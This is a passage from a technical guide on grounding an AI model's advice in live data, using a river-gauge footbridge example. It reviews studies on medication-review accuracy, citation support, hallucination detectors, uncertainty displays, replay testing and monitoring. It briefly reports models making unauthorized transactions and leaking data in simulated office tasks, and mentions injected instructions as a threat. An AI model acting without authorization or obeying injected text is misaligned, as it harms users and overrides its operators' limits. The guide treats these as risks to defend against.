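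Software should enforce that limit, because instructing a model to ask before acting is less reliable. In OpenAI's simulated office tasks, a policy on when to seek approval cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorized transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%, and Astra's from 6.8% to 4.3%. Astra leaked data about as often with the policy (4.5%) as without it (4.3%). These tasks tested ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions more than deliberate attacks, but an attacker who planted instructions would exploit the same lapses.

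A list of approved sources keeps out most of the web but reduces coverage somewhat. The list has to name specific pages, such as a council's page for bridge closures, because approving the council's whole website might also let in public comments or documents that residents have uploaded. Attackers can also break into approved sites.

Only a comparison with an independent source tests the number itself. If someone reads 3.09 m off the gauge board at 16:20, the feed's 16:15 figure of 2.92 m can't be right, since the river would have had to rise 17 cm in five minutes. The assistant should then give both figures and stop confirming that the bridge can stay open. Software can't easily tell whether two online sources are independent, because a weather site and a news site may both show 2.92 m after copying it from the agency's feed. The town could have someone read the board early in every flood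 and again before the feed's figures come close to the bridge's limit.

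## Moving from a correct reading to sound advice

The duty officer asked whether the bridge could stay open, and "2.84 m at 14:15" does not answer that. To answer, the assistant has to derive further claims from the reading, and each kind of claim needs data that the reading doesn't contain.

| Kind of claim | At the footbridge | What it needs beyond the 14:15 reading |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with a threshold | "The river was below 3.10 m." | The closing level, measured from the same zero mark |
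| Trend | "The river is rising." | Earlier readings and the gauge's margin of error |
| Forecast | "It will reach the limit this afternoon." | The rate of rise and a reason to expect it to continue, such as a rain forecast |
| Recommendation | "Keep the bridge open." | The town's closing rule, the time needed to close the bridge, and the cost of being wrong either way |

Any of these claims can be wrong even when the reading is right. If the gauge is accurate to 0.02 m, the difference between two readings could be off by up to 0.04 m. A measured rise of 0.03 m since 14:00 is therefore too small to show that the river is rising, but a rise of 0.12 m since 13:15 is large enough. The forecast that the river will reach 3.10 m at 16:25 is less certain. It would reach that level at 18:35 if it rose at half the present rate, or at 15:07 if it rose at 0.30 m an hour, the fastest rate on record.

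Even a simple comparison depends on choosing the right threshold. *The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent* (2025), which describes an assistant for data from wearable devices, gives the example question "Is a blood pressure of 137 over 83 fine?" British guidance sets the threshold for high blood pressure at 140/90 for clinic readings and 135/85 for the average of home readings, so the answer depends on where the reading was taken.

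Users can also supply a wrong threshold. In *Can you trust AI?*, an article for the British consumer group Which?, Laughlin describes asking ChatGPT how to invest a "£25k annual Isa allowance" (an ISA is a tax-free savings account). ChatGPT gave advice without pointing out that the allowance was £20,000. If the officer wrongly writes that the bridge closes at 3.60 m, the assistant should correct the figure before advising.

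### Advice from patients' records

Google's DataGemma study checked figures and conclusions separately. Nearly all the figures matched their tables, but 6–20% of the conclusions were incorrect. Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025) ran a fuller test in medicine. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, they gave OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b the health records of 277 adults in north-west England and asked it to find problems with each patient's medicines and propose what to do.

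The records were real, unlike the reference entries in the liver-injury study, but historical rather than live. The model could not consult drug references or guidelines. There was no comparison group of doctors working without the model, and an experienced clinician judged every answer.

| What the model had to do | Patients for whom it succeeded |
|---|---|
| Notice that something was wrong | 206 of 206 |
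| Identify every problem without adding false ones | 121 of 206 |
| Also propose the right action | 71 of 206 |
| Recognize that nothing was wrong | 59 of 71 |

The model was 95.7% accurate at flagging patients, but its whole answer was right for only 130 patients, or 46.9%. The researchers had already excluded 23 patients whose records were faulty or incomplete, so bad data explain little of that gap.

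Only 25 of the 178 failures were factual errors. For 11 patients, the model applied a threshold that contradicted British guidelines. More often, it applied a sensible rule to the wrong person. One frail 80-year-old woman had stopped taking several heart medicines nine months earlier, and the model recommended restarting all of them. The reviewing clinician considered this inappropriate for someone at her stage of life.

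In another case, the model recommended a blood pressure drug because of high readings in a clinic, although the guidelines call for confirming them with measurements elsewhere. The readings may have been accurate, but the model was wrong to recommend treatment before getting the second measurement. An assistant might make a similar mistake by ordering an evacuation after one strange gauge reading.

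The 46.9% may be too high, because the clinician saw the model's answer before judging the patient and may have been swayed by it. But the records contained no free-text notes, so the model often lacked context a doctor would have had. Normand and colleagues judged that about 92% of the failures would have caused mild harm or none if someone had followed the advice without review. They judged one failure, a recommendation to stop a heart drug immediately, to be potentially severe.

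Two studies in Kenya come closer to live use because clinicians had the advice while seeing patients. Normand and colleagues summarize a trial by Korom and colleagues that covered 39,849 visits to 15 Nairobi clinics. Clinicians with an assistant built into the electronic records made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Differences in how patients later said they felt were small and not statistically significant.

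The other study, *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026), took place in sixteen clinics. The assistant's guidance agreed with local guidelines in 99% of cases, yet 7.8% of encounters included an actively harmful recommendation, most often an unsuitable medicine. Clinicians fully or partly adopted the harmful advice in 59% of those encounters, or about one in 22 of all encounters. Follow-up found no resulting harm to patients. Still, human review is an imperfect safeguard, even when the reviewer is a trained clinician.

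### Forecasts and sleep data

The closest evidence on rivers concerns forecasts. *Community HydroAgent* (2026) describes a system in which a language model narrows estimates of a flood's peak and volume, with its reasoning bounded by written rules from expert forecasters. The researchers tested the system with five models on the South Yamhill River basin in the United States, and compared each version with the same workflow without this narrowing.

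Kling–Gupta efficiency measures how closely predicted flows match recorded ones and equals 1 for a perfect match. The median score was 0.723–0.753 with the models and 0.662 without them. That is a real gain, although it comes from a single basin. It is also only a gain in forecasting, and a town needs more than a better forecast of the peak to decide when to close a bridge.

SAGE, the sleep assistant from Lee and colleagues, has a similar gap. They have not yet tested it with users, so there is no evidence on whether its advice helps anyone sleep.

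### Rules in code and rules left to the model

A builder can have the model apply the closing rule to the reading, or have ordinary software apply the rule and the model explain the result.

Consistency is a strong reason to use code. When Normand and colleagues ran the same patients' records through the model repeatedly, it flagged 96.4% of the patients it had flagged the first time. But it cleared only 62.9% of those it had first cleared, and flagged a problem in the other repeats. Software that compares 2.84 with 3.10 gives the same result every time. The town can also test the software on past floods and see exactly which rule it applied.

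Several systems already leave calculations to code rather than to the language model. *AutoCF* (2026), a tool for simulating floods, calculates every scientific quantity in code before a small language model interprets the results. *Bloom* (2025), a fitness coach that queries data from wearable devices, lets its model request data for "last week" and works out the dates in software, because models proved unreliable at date arithmetic.

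*Project Hermes* (2026), a system that follows up possible health signals from wearable devices, restricts the model further. Clinical templates determine the content of each question, and the model only rephrases it. Software checks that the new wording contains every key symptom term, and uses the original template if any are missing. A bridge assistant could similarly check that the model's reply contains the level, the time and the verdict that the code produced.

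The main reason to use a model is that it can answer questions no programmer foresaw. Suppose the officer asks at 14:40 whether a charity run can go ahead, with 200 people crossing the bridge at 15:30 and returning at 16:45. The closing rule considers only the present level, at which the bridge is open. A model can compare the runners' return with the projected time of 16:25 and point out that the bridge may be closed by then. Lee and colleagues make a similar argument against scripted sleep assistants, which cannot make a comparison, such as this month against last, unless someone has scripted it.

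Moving a rule into code doesn't make it a good rule either. Software programmed to restart heart medicines whenever a patient with heart disease has stopped them would have made the same mistake with the 80-year-old woman every time. Normand and colleagues found 49 patients for whom the model applied a standard guideline or threshold without enough regard for the individual. The code is easier to trust at the bridge because a closing level has fewer exceptions than a prescribing guideline.

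The two approaches combine well if the code sets a limit that the model cannot relax. At 3.12 m the software requires closure, and the model cannot override this even if the rain has stopped. Below 3.10 m the model may still advise caution, as with the charity run. This works because closing a footbridge early usually means only a detour for people. It would not work for medicines, because stopping a drug and continuing it can both do harm. For medicines, the software should pass difficult cases to a clinician.

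### How people judge the answers

The benefit of a model's advice also depends on whether users follow it when it is right and question it when it is wrong. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested this with 46 physicians, who answered medical questions first alone and then with a model's answer and its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When they had been wrong and the model was right, they adopted its answer 64.3% of the time. But when they had been right and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer only 64.6% of the time.

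Showing how a figure was calculated seems to help. Law, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, asked people with data-related jobs to rate ten statements about visits to a shopping website from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). One group saw the statements alone, another saw them with the code behind them, and a third saw them with a citation panel listing the steps and results in plain form. The study included two experiments, each with 90 people. All the statements were correct in the first experiment, and four were wrong in the second.

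| | No explanation | Code | Citation panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, correct statements | 0.93 | 2.44 | 2.55 |
| Second experiment, correct statements | 1.11 | 2.40 | 2.79 |
| Second experiment, wrong statements | 1.63 | 0.03 | −2.17 |

Without an explanation, people believed the wrong statements at least as readily as the correct ones, but with the panel they firmly rejected the wrong ones. The panel also marked each error in red, which the code did not, so the −2.17 shows only that people notice an error when software has already found it. That leaves open what they do with a citation attached to an undetected error, such as a link to the record from the wrong Mill Lane gauge. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) reviews earlier experiments and reports that access to sources may help people spot wrong answers, but citations can also raise trust when the support is weak.

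Participants in Law's experiments had the panel open, but in ordinary use few people look. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, watched 12 students use nine chatbots to answer questions and judge the accuracy of the replies. Even with ChatGPT, which got the most engagement, the students hovered over about 22% of references and clicked on about 12%. They were mostly satisfied with the answers anyway. The sample is very small, but these students had been asked to assess accuracy, so a busy duty officer might well click less.

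People describe their own habits more favorably. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 American chatbot users, of whom 94.7% said they sometimes checked answers and another 14 people said they always did. People who trust an assistant more may also be less likely to check it. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, found a modest negative correlation (−0.29) between trust in the system and use of the underlying evidence.

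### Stating uncertainty

Warren and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 5,151 people each saw a screenshot of a chatbot's answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine. The answer came with a confidence label, a percentage, source icons, sources combined with cautious or confident wording, or nothing extra. People could barely tell correct answers from incorrect ones, rating their accuracy 3.78 and 3.63 respectively on a five-point scale. They trusted the chatbot slightly more with a simple label or source icons than with a percentage, but these differences largely disappeared once they learned whether the answer was correct.

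These averages combine high- and low-confidence versions, so they show little about whether people trusted an answer marked 85% more than one marked 30%. The researchers' interviews suggest that many people would not know what the percentage meant. Some of the eight interviewees took it as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the source. The experiment also tested confidence percentages, not exact measurements, so it does not show whether people trust "2.84 m" more than "well below the limit".

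More detail about uncertainty doesn't necessarily make people more careful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with a model's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer, another saw a score for each reasoning step, and a third saw a colour behind each word that darkened with uncertainty. A fourth group saw no uncertainty information.

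| Uncertainty shown for | Effect compared with showing none |
|---|---|
| The whole answer | Less confidence in their own answers |
| Each reasoning step | Less confidence in their own answers, and fewer web searches and link checks |
| Each word | More agreement with the model |

None of the displays reliably made people's answers more accurate. People seem to have relied on the scores for each step instead of checking elsewhere, which is risky when the model producing the scores may be overconfident. General warnings are not much better. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites evidence that warnings change people's awareness more readily than their behaviour.

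These experiments all used medical questions, general knowledge or stored data, not live readings. With a river level, unlike most of that material, the assistant can express uncertainty in a form the officer can act on, such as "It could reach the limit soon after 15:00", which is easier to use than "85% confident".

### What a good answer shows

Because so few users open a source, the reply itself has to contain the facts that decide the matter. *A Task-Oriented Multi-Agent Framework for Complex Wearable Health Analysis* (2026) offers a useful order for health advice, which moves from the evidence to its interpretation, then to an action and, where the data allow, something to monitor or a time to review it. For an urgent question it makes sense to put the action first. Under the stricter maximum-age rule, a good reply at 14:40 would be:

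"Yes, for now. The footbridge gauge read 2.84 m at 14:15, 0.26 m below the town's closing level of 3.10 m. The river was rising 0.12 m an hour. At that rate it would reach the closing level at about 16:25, but at the fastest rise on record it could do so soon after 15:00. I wouldn't rely on this reading after 14:48. I suggest checking the gauge board then and asking me again at 15:20, when new gauge data are due."

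| Part of the answer | In this reply | Mistake it helps the officer catch |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 2.84 m | A figure that doesn't match the gauge board |
| Time | 14:15 | An old reading presented as current |
| Source | The footbridge gauge, with a link to the record | A reading from the gauge upstream |
| Rule applied | The bridge closes at 3.10 m | A wrong closing level |
| Uncertainty | 16:25 at the present rate, soon after 15:00 at the fastest | Treating a projection as a promise |
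| When to ask again | Gauge board at 14:48, new data at 15:20 | Acting on the reply after a long meeting |

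## Checking answers and testing the whole system

The reply suggested for 14:40 contains nine figures, and a busy duty officer won't check them all. Software can check most of them before the reply appears. But an answer can be wrong even when every figure is right, so a builder also needs to test the whole system on cases with known answers and keep testing after release.

### Proof-Carrying Numbers

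Solatorio (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, a proposal from the World Bank, describes a way to check each figure against the retrieved data. At the footbridge, it would work like this:

1. The gauge service returns the 14:15 record with an identifier, such as "r1". The record gives the quantity, place, time, value and unit.
2. The model writes its reply and attaches a tag to each figure, naming the record it came from. The figure 2.84 carries the tag "r1".
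3. A separate program looks up r1 and compares its value with the figure in the reply.
4. If the two match, the screen shows a mark beside the figure. If they don't, it shows a warning. A figure without a tag gets neither.

The display software adds the mark, so the model can't create one by writing a tick or the word "verified", even if it follows an injected instruction to do so. If the model omits a tag, the figure appears without a mark.

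The builder decides whether a match requires exact equality or allows rounding, a change of scale (such as to thousands), or a small difference for a figure preceded by "about". In Solatorio's example, the Philippines' economic growth in 2024 was 5.69201612823412% in the World Bank's data. The model wrote 5.69%, and the software showed a warning because the rule required exact equality.

A loose rounding rule would be worse at the bridge. The proposal rounds both figures before comparing them, so if the town allowed rounding to one decimal place, a reply of 3.06 m would match a record of 3.14 m, because both round to 3.1. The officer would see a mark beside a reply that put the river below the limit when it was above it. The town should require a match to the centimetre.

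The check also covers only the figure and not the words around it. The model in the example wrote that growth "is projected to be" 5.69%, although nothing in the record described the value as a projection. At the footbridge, each of these replies would pass:

| Reply in which the level matches its tagged record | What is wrong |
|---|---|
| "The Mill Lane gauge read 2.41 m at 14:15." | The record is from the gauge ten miles upstream |
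| "The footbridge gauge read 2.72 m at 14:15." | The model tagged the 13:15 record |
| "The footbridge gauge read 2.84 m at 14:15." | The reply leaves out the rise |
| "The river was at 2.84 m at 14:15, so the bridge is safe all evening." | The conclusion doesn't follow |

A builder can close some of these gaps. If the display software prints the place and time from the same record as the level, the model can't pair 2.72 m with the wrong time. The tags also show which records the reply used, so software can reject a reply that lacks the rate of rise or the closing level. Solatorio suggests extending the method to calculated values. The town's software could calculate the 0.26 m margin and the projected time of 16:25, give each an identifier, and check them like readings, though none of these checks can establish whether the evening will be safe.

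Solatorio proves that the software never marks a figure that fails the rule, but doesn't report how often models tag their figures, saying only that early experiments were encouraging. Solatorio also warns that users may take the mark as a guarantee of the whole answer, so "Matches the gauge record" would be a better label than "verified".

### Checking the rest of the reply

An automated judge is a language model that reads an answer and the retrieved text and decides whether the text supports the answer. A builder can use one to check remarks such as "Levels like this are normal for the time of year," which can't be checked by comparing figures.

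*RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) first splits each answer into separate claims. A judge compares each claim with overlapping blocks of 25 sentences from the retrieved text, then with the whole text. It labels the claim as supported, contradicted or absent, and one bad claim is enough to flag the answer. In the paper's example, an assistant says that a free trial includes priority email support. The retrieved policy doesn't mention support, so the judge labels the claim absent.

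They tested it on 408 answers based on retrieved documents.

| Checker | Flagged answers that were faulty (precision) | Faulty answers that it flagged (recall) |
|---|---|---|
| Claim by claim, with GPT-4o mini as judge | 85% | 72% |
| Claim by claim, with GLM-4.7 as judge | 81% | 98% |
| One direct prompt to GPT-4o mini | 86% | 63% |
| Vectara, a commercial detector | 100% | 27% |

Vectara's detector raised no false alarms but missed nearly three-quarters of the faulty answers. Prompting a language model to check whole answers reached 63% recall, and splitting the answers into claims raised that only to 72%, so most of the advantage over Vectara's detector came from prompting a language model. Splitting helped much more with locating the error within an answer, raising the F1 score from 0.08 to 0.40. Changing the judge model also made a large difference.

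Contradictions were hard to identify, as they were for the detectors in ToolHACE. On a larger set of 2,675 answers, the claim-by-claim checker correctly labelled only 41% of the answers that contradicted their source, though it may have flagged some of the rest as unsupported.

All these scores depend on how many errors the human reviewers found, because a detector loses points for flagging an error they missed. The original reviewers of the 408 answers marked 86 faulty passages, and later reviewers marked 865. When Yu and colleagues rechecked the larger set, they found 1.68 times as many hallucinations as the original labels showed.

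A cheaper check measures how much a sentence depends on the retrieved text. Bouke (2026), in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, has a language model calculate how probable each piece of a finished sentence is, once with the retrieved text and once without it. The score for the sentence is

gap = average of [ln *p*(with text) − ln *p*(without text)]

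Suppose the model gives "2.84" a probability of 0.90 with the gauge record in its input and 0.02 without it. The difference in natural logarithms is 3.8, so the record clearly matters. If "normal" has a probability of 0.30 with the record and 0.25 without it, the difference is only 0.18. A sentence is suspect if the average difference across its words is low.

Bouke compared this test with others using AUC, the probability that a random unsupported sentence looks more suspicious than a random supported one. Guessing scores 0.5. These are results on RAGTruth, a collection of answers based on retrieved documents:

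| Check | AUC | Computing per sentence (billions of operations) |
|---|---|---|
| Gap, using a model with 1.5 billion parameters | 0.717 | 429 |
| Gap and other measures, using 14 billion parameters | 0.773 | 17,897 |
| MiniCheck, a model trained to check facts | 0.831 | 717 |
| Automated judge, using 14 billion parameters | 0.853 | 20,376 |

MiniCheck looks like the best value, since it was nearly as accurate as the judge at about one twenty-eighth of the computing cost. The gap test, however, needs no specially trained model and can also identify the passage a sentence probably came from. Three people judged 120 of these passages and found that 82.5% supported the sentence at least partly.

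All the checks did worse on a collection of short factual answers, where even the judge scored only 0.714. The gap test is less reliable there because the model may be able to produce the answer without the text. It should work better on a live river reading, which a model cannot have learned in training, but Bouke did not test live data. The gap test also misses sentences that accurately repeat the wrong passage, so it would not flag the reading from the other Mill Lane gauge.

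Confidence prediction estimates how likely the system is to be right. In *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction*, Geissler, Carella and colleagues (2026) score retrieval and the final answer separately. For retrieval, they used questions with known sources to set a cut-off that 90% of the correct passages would pass. If new questions resemble the old ones, at least one passage should pass for about 90% of them.

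This worked reasonably well on most of the 13 test collections, but two collections of financial questions reached only 61% and 76%. The search had often left the correct passage out of its ten results, and a cut-off can't restore a passage the search missed. Discarding the low-scoring passages then made the answers worse, and on one financial collection the share of consistent answers fell from 65% to 50%. Systems that work with measurements may have the same problem, because the financial questions are probably the closest of the 13 collections to that kind of data.

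Geissler and colleagues scored the answer with a small classifier trained on how much attention the model gave each retrieved passage while writing. It reached an AUC of up to 0.77. A version that also used attention to the question and the instructions reached 0.82, but the researchers advise against it because it had partly learned which kinds of question tend to get wrong answers. Knowing the kind of question would not help at the footbridge, where almost every question is about the river. Both versions need access to the model's internals.

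Any of these detectors can produce mostly false alarms if errors are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 replies contain an unsupported remark, and a detector finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the sound replies. It will flag 18 faulty replies and 49 sound ones. Bouke therefore recommends using such a detector to choose replies for a person to review, and setting its threshold based on the cost of a review and the real error rate.

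The duty officer can't wait for a review. But if software inserts the level, time and verdict, the detector has to check only the model's additional remarks. If the detector flags a remark, the software can delete it and send the rest, so the officer loses very little from a false alarm.

### Whether citations support the claims

A link to the record lets the officer check a reply, if the link works and the record supports the reply. Early AI search engines often gave links that didn't work. In March 2025, Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reported the Tow Center for Digital Journalism's test of eight of these tools. The researchers chose ten articles from each of 20 news publishers, gave each tool an excerpt from each article, and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. An ordinary Google search for any of the excerpts returned the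 original article among the first three results.

The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles, expressed doubt in only 15 of its answers and never declined to answer. Grok 3 gave 200 citations, 154 of which led to error pages.

Some publishers had blocked some of the tools, which made the task harder, but a tool could still have answered "I don't know". The test measured whether the tools could identify an article, not whether a cited page supported a claim.

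Newer tools seem to invent far fewer links. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) draws on conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek donated by 613 people, and on its own tests. Only 1–2% of the citations had invented addresses. This result isn't directly comparable with the Tow Center's, because it is easier for a chatbot to cite pages it has just found than to trace an excerpt.

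The citations were less reliable as evidence. Only 30–46% of claims had support in the citation right after them. Others had support in another of the reply's citations or in a page that the chatbot had retrieved but not cited. At least 15–20% had no support in any retrieved page. In ChatGPT's replies, these claims averaged 2.84 out of 5 for factual accuracy, compared with 3.47 for claims that the adjacent citation supported. Amani and colleagues used a different language model to judge each platform, so small differences between platforms mean little.

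Research reports show the same weakness. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models search the web and write reports, then checked each citation in three ways. These are four of the models:

| Model | Link works | Page is on the topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
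| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Both models' citations became less accurate when they searched more. As the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of GPT-5.4's citations that supported their claims fell from 79% to 17%, and Claude Opus 4.6's share fell from 80% to 58%. The researchers suspect that models mix up facts when they have to combine many sources.

The method may exaggerate the problem, because when a citation comes at the end of a passage, Onweller and colleagues apply it to every uncited sentence before it, even if the model meant it for only one. Other tests have produced quite different figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) mentions one benchmark on which citation accuracy ranged from 78% to 94%, and another on which the best system scored 65% for citation quality. All the tests found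 a substantial share of citations that didn't support the claim, but none of these percentages predicts how a particular assistant will do.

The bridge assistant can avoid most of this because it needs only a few records. Software can build the link from the station number and observation time, so the model never has to write the URL. The link should open the archived 14:15 record rather than the gauge's current page, which will soon show a different level.

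### A score that can rise when retrieval fails

Automated scores can be misleading even when the software calculates them correctly. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Bal and Puhan, 2026) compared five ways of searching a collection of medical research. GPT-4o mini answered 250 questions with each method and again with no retrieved text. All scores run from 0 to 1.

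| | Faithfulness | Relevance of the answer to the question |
|---|---|---|
| Five search methods | 0.893–0.902 | 0.658–0.701 |
| No retrieved text | 0.978 | 0.287 |

Answers generated without retrieved text had the highest faithfulness score, 0.978. The scoring software counted an answer as faithful if it did not contradict the retrieved text, and these answers had no text to contradict. Bal and Puhan point out that the score results from this definition and warn against using faithfulness on its own.

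Suppose the footbridge assistant loses its connection to the gauge and starts answering "about 2.3 m" from memory. With this definition, its faithfulness score could rise even though the assistant has become useless. A stricter definition, which requires the record to support every claim, would score those answers zero.

Faithfulness scores also did not show which search method was better. The methods' scores for retrieving relevant passages ranged from 0.67 to 0.85, but their faithfulness scores differed by less than 0.01. The same model wrote and judged the answers, which may have made the scores too high.

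A builder should calculate faithfulness only for replies that can be checked against a record, and report how many replies had no record. Agreement with known correct answers matters more, and measuring it requires a separate set of test cases.

### Replaying archived data

The gauge's archive can supply those cases. In a replay test, software sets the assistant's clock to a past moment and provides only the data available then. For the 14:40 question, it must withhold the 15:20 batch. It must also use the readings as they first arrived, because agencies often correct their archives later, and a test on corrected data would hide faults that the assistant will face in use.

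Each case needs two reference answers. One is the best reply anyone could have given with the data available, and the other is what the river actually did. If weed had jammed the gauge at 2.84 m and no other evidence showed the fault, even a perfect assistant might have said the bridge could stay open. A better model wouldn't fix that, because the weakness is in the town's instruments.

Ordinary days will fill most of an archive, so the builder has to add difficult cases deliberately.

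| Case | How to create it | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Stale | Withhold every batch after 14:20 and ask at 16:40 | Says it can't confirm that the bridge is safe |
| Missing | Remove the footbridge gauge's readings but keep the upstream gauge's | Says it has no current reading for the footbridge |
| Failed | Make the gauge service time out | Says the lookup failed |
| Extreme but real | Replay the town's worst flood | Reports the level and says to close the bridge |
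| Faulty | Hold the level at 2.84 m while the neighbouring gauge rises | Gives the reading with a warning |
| Wrong premise | Have the officer write that the limit is 3.60 m | Corrects the limit to 3.10 m |

If the town's repair log has enough real faults, they are better to test with than invented ones, because a builder tends to invent faults that the software already recognizes.

One trial per case isn't enough, since a model can answer the same question differently each time. The Tow Center ran each of its queries only once, and Columbia Journalism Review warns that anyone who repeated them would probably get different results. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) similarly criticizes citation research for usually treating one run as a reliable measurement. Full Fact instead repeated its questions every day. If an assistant gets a question wrong 10% of the time, a single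 trial has a 90% chance of missing the problem. The chance falls to 35% with ten trials and 4% with 30.

The wording of the test questions should vary as well. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026) reports that imperfect questions caused severe problems in an audit of six chatbots on current news. At the bridge, the tests should include "bridge ok??" and "Still all right?" as well as complete sentences.

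### Finding the weakest step

A sound answer depends on four steps. The assistant must fetch the right record (*R*), the record must be current enough (*C*), the model must read it correctly (*M*), and the inference must be sound (*I*). The probability that all four succeed is

P(sound answer) = P(*R*) × P(*C* | *R*) × P(*M* | *R*, *C*) × P(*I* | *R*, *C*, *M*)

The vertical bar means "given that", so each probability counts only the cases in which the earlier steps succeeded. With invented figures, 1,000 questions might turn out like this:

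| Step | Chance of success if the earlier steps succeeded | Questions still on course |
|---|---|---|
| Right record | 0.97 | 970 |
| Current enough | 0.98 | 951 |
| Read correctly | 0.98 | 932 |
| Sound inference | 0.93 | 866 |

Every step succeeds at least 93% of the time, but only about 87% of the answers are sound. Raising the success rate of inference from 93% to 99% would increase that share to about 92%, while making the reading perfect would increase it to only about 88%. A builder might well work on misread figures first because they are the easiest errors to count, but fixing them would gain very little.

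The invented 0.93 may be too high for a model working alone. In the DataGemma study, only 72–76% of the conclusions drawn from retrieved tables were accurate, although those questions were harder than comparing one level with one limit. Having ordinary code apply the closing rule is probably the easiest improvement to make.

The builder should measure all four steps on the same replayed cases, because the steps can fail together. For example, trouble at the agency might delay the footbridge's readings and also cause the service to return the wrong station. Testing each step on its own set of questions would miss these joint failures.

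Scoring the steps as well as the verdict is also important. The bridge is open on most days, so an assistant that reads the wrong gauge could still give the right verdict well over 87% of the time until the first flood.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose the assistant gets through 300 independent trials without an error. Its true error rate could still be about 1%. If the rate is *p*, the chance of *n* trials without an error is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the test can't rule out with 95% confidence:

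(1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.01

A good approximation is 3/*n*.

| Trials without an error | Error rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single error in 300 trials would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

The formula requires independent trials that resemble real use. Asking about each of 30 readings in ten different wordings makes 300 trials, but they are not independent, because an assistant that misunderstands one reading may fail all ten wordings. Readings from the same flood also resemble one another. A town with six floods in its archive therefore has only about six independent examples of the conditions it most needs to test, however many questions it asks about each flood.

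The acceptable error rate depends on how much harm each error does. Suppose 1,000 people a year ask about the bridge, 50 of them while the river is above the limit. The town measures harm in ten-minute walks to the gauge board and accepts harm equal to 20 walks a year from each kind of error. The harm figures below are invented, and a real town would have to set its own.

| Error | Cost of one error, in walks | Acceptable number | Acceptable rate |
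|---|---|---|---|
| Needless refusal | 1 | 20 a year | 2% of questions |
| Needless advice to close | 20 | 1 a year | 0.1% of questions |
| "Open" when the river is above the limit | 2,000 | 1 in 100 years | 1 in 5,000 flood questions |

About 150 trials without a needless refusal would support the 2% rate. Supporting the rate in the last row would take about 15,000 independent flood questions answered without an error, more than any town could collect.

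The town therefore has to rely on the code that applies the closing level, rather than on trials of the model, to prevent the worst error. It can test that code on every level from 0 to 6 m in 1 cm steps, which takes only 601 cases. The remaining risk is that the reading is wrong, and more tests of the language model won't reduce it.

### Monitoring after release

Before the officer relies on the assistant, the town can have it answer real questions for a season while the officer sees only the usual gauge page. This exposes problems that an archive may not contain, such as a slow connection during a storm.

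After release, the software should save each question and reply, the data record used for the reply, when that data was observed and retrieved, and the versions of the model and its instructions. Without the original record, nobody can later tell whether an error came from the assistant or from the gauge.

| What to watch | What a change might mean |
|---|---|
| Data age when the reply appears | The agency is publishing late, or a cache has stopped updating |
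| Share of replies that refuse or report a failed lookup | The service is down, or a station has a new number |
| Figures without a tag or with a warning | A new model version follows the tagging instructions less well |
| Difference between the gauge and the gauge board | The sensor is drifting |
| Projected and actual times of reaching the limit | The rule for projections no longer suits the river |

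Live data make the last of these comparisons easy. At 14:40 nobody knows whether the river will reach 3.10 m at 16:25, but by evening the archive shows whether and when it did. Software can score every projection this way without a human reviewer. This method can't detect a faulty gauge, because the archive contains the same fault, so someone still has to read the board regularly.

People should also review a random sample of replies, including some that no detector flagged, to find out what the detectors miss. They should review every reply given during a flood, since there will be few of these and they matter most.

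The town should rerun the replay tests after every change to the model or its instructions, since changing the instructions alone can alter behaviour. When Amani and colleagues gave OpenAI's o4-mini the search instructions from another OpenAI model, it searched the web for 478 of 1,000 prompts, down from 634. Companies may also update a model without changing its name, so the town should replay a small set of cases every day. If the assistant fails one of the flood cases, the software should stop giving verdicts and show the officer only the latest reading, its time and the closing level until someone finds the cause.
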